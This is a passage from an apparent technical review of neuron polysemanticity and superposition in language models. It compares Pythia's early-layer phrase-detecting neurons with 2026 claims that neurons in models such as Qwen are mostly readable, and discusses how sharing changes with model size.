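Other parts of the setup fit Pythia less well. The shared neurons in the experiments represented one feature with positive activations and the other with negative ones, but Pythia's GELU maps large negative inputs to nearly zero. The experiments also pushed activations towards zero with an explicit penalty, which the report acknowledges is not very common in practice. Finally, the mechanism tends to leave each feature on a single neuron, so it could explain why neuron 111 responds to so many phrases, but not why several neurons respond to "social security".

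Lecomte and colleagues don't claim that accidents explain all polysemanticity, and both causes could operate in the same layer. Telling them apart would require counting the features. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, someone would have to specify how later layers read the features, then show that those layers can recover more features than the original layer has neurons.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks a count would find no more features than neurons. Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for it is greater, but not in MLP neurons. One reason is that superposition in both places would create too much interference, and correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Another is that VPD, a method for splitting a model's weights into separate components, found fewer active MLP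 components than there are neurons. This is closer to a count of features than anything in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, but a component of the weights is not necessarily a feature, and one component might help to recognise many phrases.

### The 2026 dispute over readable neurons

In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had been wrong to give up on neurons. One of them, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition in image models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now argues that this evidence was misread. The essay estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

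Qwen's neurons are gated, so each computes two numbers from its input, applies a nonlinear function to one, and multiplies the result by the other. The output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts these two directions, or poles, separately. A neuron that responds positively to one thing and negatively to something unrelated therefore counts as two clean poles, although it would be polysemantic by the definition used for Pythia. Gating also gives a neuron another way to detect a bigram, because multiplying a signal for "social" by a signal for "security" gives zero unless both are present.

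Cammarata's alternative to superposition is recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning during training and develops others from it. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". On this view, when a network is short of neurons, they take on broader concepts instead of unrelated ones. In Cammarata's image models, for example, a single neuron covered many kinds of car. If neurons in Pythia-70M developed the same way, it should be possible to trace the triggers of neuron 111 back to an original meaning. EleutherAI released snapshots of the Pythia models from throughout training, so researchers could check.

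*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, is more cautious. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and grouped each neuron's firings by their role in the model's computation. Most neurons had only one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were "genuinely polysemantic". The researchers concentrated on strong activations after finding that removing the weakest 92.2% at each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Strong activations may give an incomplete picture of phrase detectors like those in Pythia, because "social security" activates its three neurons less strongly than some other inputs do.

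The choice of model may also have helped. Goodfire used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) found that in two other models of this type, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router having already sorted the tokens. The group hasn't tested the 90% estimate or run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends less on the token's identity.

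In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, cite *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* among the works that led the field away from neurons. They examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks polysemantic judging by its inputs, because it fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on a question about the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the answer "John".

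*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* explains that a neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so it can fire in many different situations and still make only one kind of contribution. Gurnee and colleagues assumed the opposite about neuron 111. They wrote that when it fires, the model gets mixed signals that both "prime factors" and "International Coven" are present. They had looked only at what activates the neuron, not at what it adds to the residual stream.

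The 2026 work is consistent with the observation that early Pythia neurons fire on many unrelated phrases, but it challenges the inference that the output of such neurons must be muddled. The challenge is weaker for early layers because the "John" neuron is in layer 28 of 32, close to where the model predicts the next word. A neuron in layer 1 mostly provides input to later layers, and its vector may mean little until other neurons have added theirs.

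Arora and colleagues found that circuits are as sparse in neurons as in learned features. This is compatible with either view, because a circuit that recognised "social security" with three shared neurons would also be sparse.

Cammarata notes that the share of neurons with one job varies with depth, so a high overall figure is compatible with heavy sharing in a few layers. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, and the first two contain only about 3% of its neurons. If all of those were like neuron 111, the 90% estimate could still be right. The claim that superposition dominates the first quarter of layers is harder to reconcile with that estimate. The first 16 layers of Qwen3-32B hold a quarter of its neurons, so if all of those were like neuron 111, the share with one main job could be at most 75%. For the 90% estimate to hold, no more than about 40% of them could be like neuron 111. If the proportion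 in Pythia's early layers is higher than that, either the newer models differ from Pythia, or heavy sharing is confined to fewer layers than the weight pattern suggested, or one of the two methods is inaccurate.

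## What changed with model size

Model size may explain some of the difference between Pythia and those newer models. Qwen3-32B has almost five times as many parameters as the largest model that Gurnee and colleagues tested. If neurons respond to fewer unrelated phrases as models grow, the findings of heavy sharing in Pythia and mostly readable neurons in Qwen could both be correct.

There is some reason to expect this, because larger models have more neurons to go round:

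| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Total neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 2,048 | 12,288 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8,192 | 131,072 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 8,192 | 196,608 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 10,240 | 327,680 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 16,384 | 524,288 |

The largest model has about a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, but its layers are only eight times as wide. A layer of Pythia-70M has one neuron for every 1.2 million possible bigrams, and a layer of Pythia-6.9B has one for every 150,000. If one bigram in ten thousand is useful, as guessed earlier, there are about 120 useful bigrams per neuron in a layer of the smallest model and 15 in a layer of the largest, so useful bigrams outnumber the neurons in a layer at every size. A wider layer could have fewer phrases sharing each neuron if it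 detected the same phrases as a narrower one, but larger models probably also detect more phrases.

### What the probes found

Gurnee and colleagues compared the models by varying $k$, the number of neurons a probe may use. From each layer, they selected the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference in average activation, then used adaptive thresholding to reduce the probe from 256 neurons to one. For each model, they took the F1 score of the best layer and averaged the scores within each type of feature. A model represents a feature more sparsely if a probe can reach a given score with fewer neurons.

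Across more than a hundred features of ten types, representations became sparser on average as models grew, but the types differed. Representations of programming languages and of facts about people became sparser. Those of compound words and parts of speech hardly changed, which surprised the researchers. For some of the simplest features of plain text, such as capitalization, the smallest models seemed to have the sparsest representations.

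The average isn't evidence that superposition in the early layers fades with size, because the features that best demonstrate it stayed about the same. The flat result for compound words doesn't show that the amount of sharing is constant either, because the near misses don't test how many unrelated phrases a neuron responds to. Even single neurons also scored almost perfectly, which left little room for improvement.

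Some of the rise in scores for programming languages may come from having more neurons to choose from. The best of 524,288 neurons will tend to score higher than the best of 12,288, even if neurons in the larger model are no more specialised.

Neuron 0 in layer 1 is better evidence that sharing persists, because it responds to many unrelated n-grams in all seven models. The large weights and negative biases also appear in the early layers across the family. These findings suggest that sharing occurs at every size, but they don't measure how much.

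As models grow, a neuron can also become easier to find but matter less. Ablating one context neuron in Pythia-6.9B raised the error by only 0.2%, compared with 8% for the French neuron in Pythia-70M. The effect was about 40 times smaller, in a model with about 43 times as many neurons. Two ablations are too few to establish a rule, but they give reason not to treat a high score for one neuron as a sign that the model depends on it.

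### Rarer features and split neurons

Gurnee and colleagues suggest two main causes for these mixed results. The first is that larger models learn more of the rare features. They take this idea from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, who propose that a model's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, or quanta, each of which the model either has or hasn't learned. Some quanta are useful more often than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first. The $k$-th most useful (this $k$ is a rank, not a number of neurons) helps with a fraction of predictions

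$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly usefulness falls off. A model that has learned the first $n$ quanta still makes avoidable errors on predictions that need the others. Adding up the rest of the list gives an avoidable error proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to the size of the model, so error falls smoothly with size even though the model learns each quantum all at once.

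The hypothesis worked well on an artificial task made of 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Small networks went from failing a subtask to solving it at a fairly definite size, while their average error declined smoothly. The results were less clear-cut for language, where Michaud and colleagues measured the error of the same seven sizes of Pythia on about 10 million tokens. For the first six models, error fell by about 6% with each doubling of parameters, but the largest model didn't fit the trend. On some tokens the error dropped sharply at one size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that predicting those tokens depends on several quanta, which is possible but makes the hypothesis harder to test.

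Applied to neurons, the idea is that compound words and parts of speech are useful enough for even Pythia-70M to learn, so they look similar at every size. Facts about people are rarer, and single neurons represent them only in larger models. This seems reasonable, but all 21 compounds came from the thousand most common bigrams, which every model should know. If size mainly affects rarer phrases, the experiment would have missed the effect.

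The quantization model even allows for more sharing in larger models. Pythia-6.9B has about 340 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M, not counting those that convert tokens to and from vectors, but only about 43 times as many neurons. If it also had 340 times as many quanta, there would be about eight times as many quanta per neuron. This calculation is very rough, because quanta may differ in how many parameters they need and a single one may involve several layers, but it shows that having more neurons doesn't guarantee less sharing.

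The second proposed cause is neuron splitting, which Elhage and colleagues had described. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters. A larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting in online posts, in place of the general one.

Splitting makes a feature appear less sparse in probing results. Suppose those three kinds of text are equally common and three neurons in the larger model each detect one of them perfectly. A one-neuron probe for capital letters then has a precision of 1 but a recall of one third, so its F1 score is 0.5, whereas a probe on the small model's general neuron scores 1. The larger model's probe needs all three neurons to match that score, though each is more specific, not more mixed.

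One cause makes features look sparser and the other makes them look less sparse, so together they can explain a curve that rises, falls or stays flat. We therefore can't use the curves to check whether the explanation is right. Gurnee and colleagues propose a more direct test of splitting, which is to train a probe to predict a general neuron's activation from the sum of a few more specific neurons. They left this for future work.

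### Limits of the comparison

All seven models come from one family and were trained on one dataset. The effect of size is also harder to isolate because the experiments used the preliminary "V0" release, whose models differ in batch size. Biderman and colleagues report that the learning rate differed too, falling to zero by the end of training in the 6.9-billion-parameter model but only to 10% of its starting value in the six smaller ones. Only three of the seven models (70 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters) share both the same batch size and the same learning-rate schedule.

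Each size also had only one training run, so researchers can't tell an effect of size from luck. This matters because Gurnee and colleagues found that some features seemed to appear and disappear somewhat randomly between sizes. Biderman and colleagues considered training several copies of each model but estimated that 25 copies would cost about $10 million.

In its model card for *Pythia-70M*, EleutherAI recommends the retrained release to new users, but the old models are still available, so researchers could repeat the comparison on both. The comparison would be more informative if they included rare phrases and counted how many unrelated n-grams activate each neuron in layer 1.

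Gurnee and colleagues thought their basic findings would probably carry over to larger models such as GPT-4. But they acknowledged that their largest model was less than a tenth the size of the leading models of 2023, and that they might have missed something that appears only at larger sizes.

### Evidence from other models

An older study, *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2024), examined Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, so an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero and the researchers could record which neurons fired. In some early layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons never fired on over 20 million tokens of varied text. Larger models had more of these dead neurons, and their remaining neurons fired less often. The second half of each network had almost no dead neurons.

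Many of the living neurons in the early layers were specialised. Voita and colleagues called a neuron a token detector if it responded to at most five tokens, fired at least 95% of the time one appeared, and rarely fired otherwise. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, and a detector's tokens were mostly variants of one word. Larger models also had more neurons that detected specific trigrams, and the number of trigrams covered jumped at 30 billion parameters.

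This seems to favour the view that larger models give more features their own neurons. Voita and colleagues argue that early layers handle a fairly small set of simple patterns, which larger models can more easily spread over dedicated neurons. Gurnee and colleagues assume instead that there are far too many patterns for dedicated neurons.

The two findings are easier to reconcile than the two explanations. The OPT study accepted neurons that responded to as many as 50 trigrams, so a neuron could count as a specialised detector while responding to dozens of unrelated phrases. A layer can also contain both dedicated detectors and neurons like neuron 111.

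The dead neurons are harder to reconcile with superposition, because it is odd for a layer to leave most of its neurons idle if it has too few for its features. Voita and colleagues note that some may detect patterns too rare to appear in their sample. A ReLU neuron that never fires also gets no training signal, so it may stay idle even if the model could use it. Pythia's GELU neurons are less prone to this, which is one reason not to assume that its larger models have as many dead neurons. Design choices can also matter, as the 350-million-parameter OPT model, which normalizes the residual stream at a different point from the others, had no dead neurons.

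Newer models don't use ReLU, so researchers instead test how many activations they can set to zero without hurting performance much. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) tested the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families this way. They set the smallest activations to zero and measured the largest share they could zero while the model retained 99% of its accuracy. This share generally rose with model size, though less regularly in Qwen, and it varied a lot between tasks.

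A forum post from November 2026 also reports that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number of them. inneratom-ai tested 23 models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to stay within a 2.9% rise in error. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of non-mixture models, though by a factor of only 1.4 in one of them. The post is weak evidence by itself, because it is the anonymous group's first on the forum and had no comments. The falling share is the better supported of its two findings.

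Sparsity in the Pythia result is measured as a number of neurons, so a flat curve for compound words means that about the same number of neurons identify a phrase at every model size. Measured as a share of the layer, even compound words became sparser in larger models, since three neurons are 0.15% of a layer in Pythia-70M but only 0.02% in Pythia-6.9B.

Neither of these studies isolates the early layers. Both measure how many neurons a model needs at one token, not how many different phrases activate each neuron across a body of text. A layer in which few neurons fire at once could have dedicated neurons or heavily shared neurons whose phrases rarely occur together.

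Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied superposition and model size directly, using models that include Pythia from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. However, they measured stored representations instead of neurons, using the matrix that turns a model's final residual stream into predictions. This matrix contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Pythia-70M has to fit about 50,000 of these vectors into 512 dimensions, and Pythia-6.9B into 4,096, so the vectors must overlap in both models.

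In a space of $m$ dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of these token vectors was roughly $1/m$. That implies about eight times less interference in Pythia-6.9B than in Pythia-70M, though both have the same number of tokens. Randomly chosen directions would also give $1/m$, so the pattern doesn't show that training arranged the vectors in any special way. The pattern also concerns single tokens at the end of the network, not the neurons near the beginning that compute phrases in the compound-word result.

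Liu and colleagues distinguish weak superposition, in which a model represents only the most common features, from strong superposition, in which it represents all features with some overlap. Theories in which models learn discrete skills in order of usefulness, such as Michaud and colleagues' theory, behave like the weak case. Liu and colleagues argue that real language models are in strong superposition, and that a larger model mainly reduces interference between features that a smaller model already represents. If the same were true of phrases in the early layers, Pythia-70M might recognise nearly as many as Pythia-6.9B, but with more false alarms from unrelated text. The near misses in the compound-word dataset would reveal few of these.
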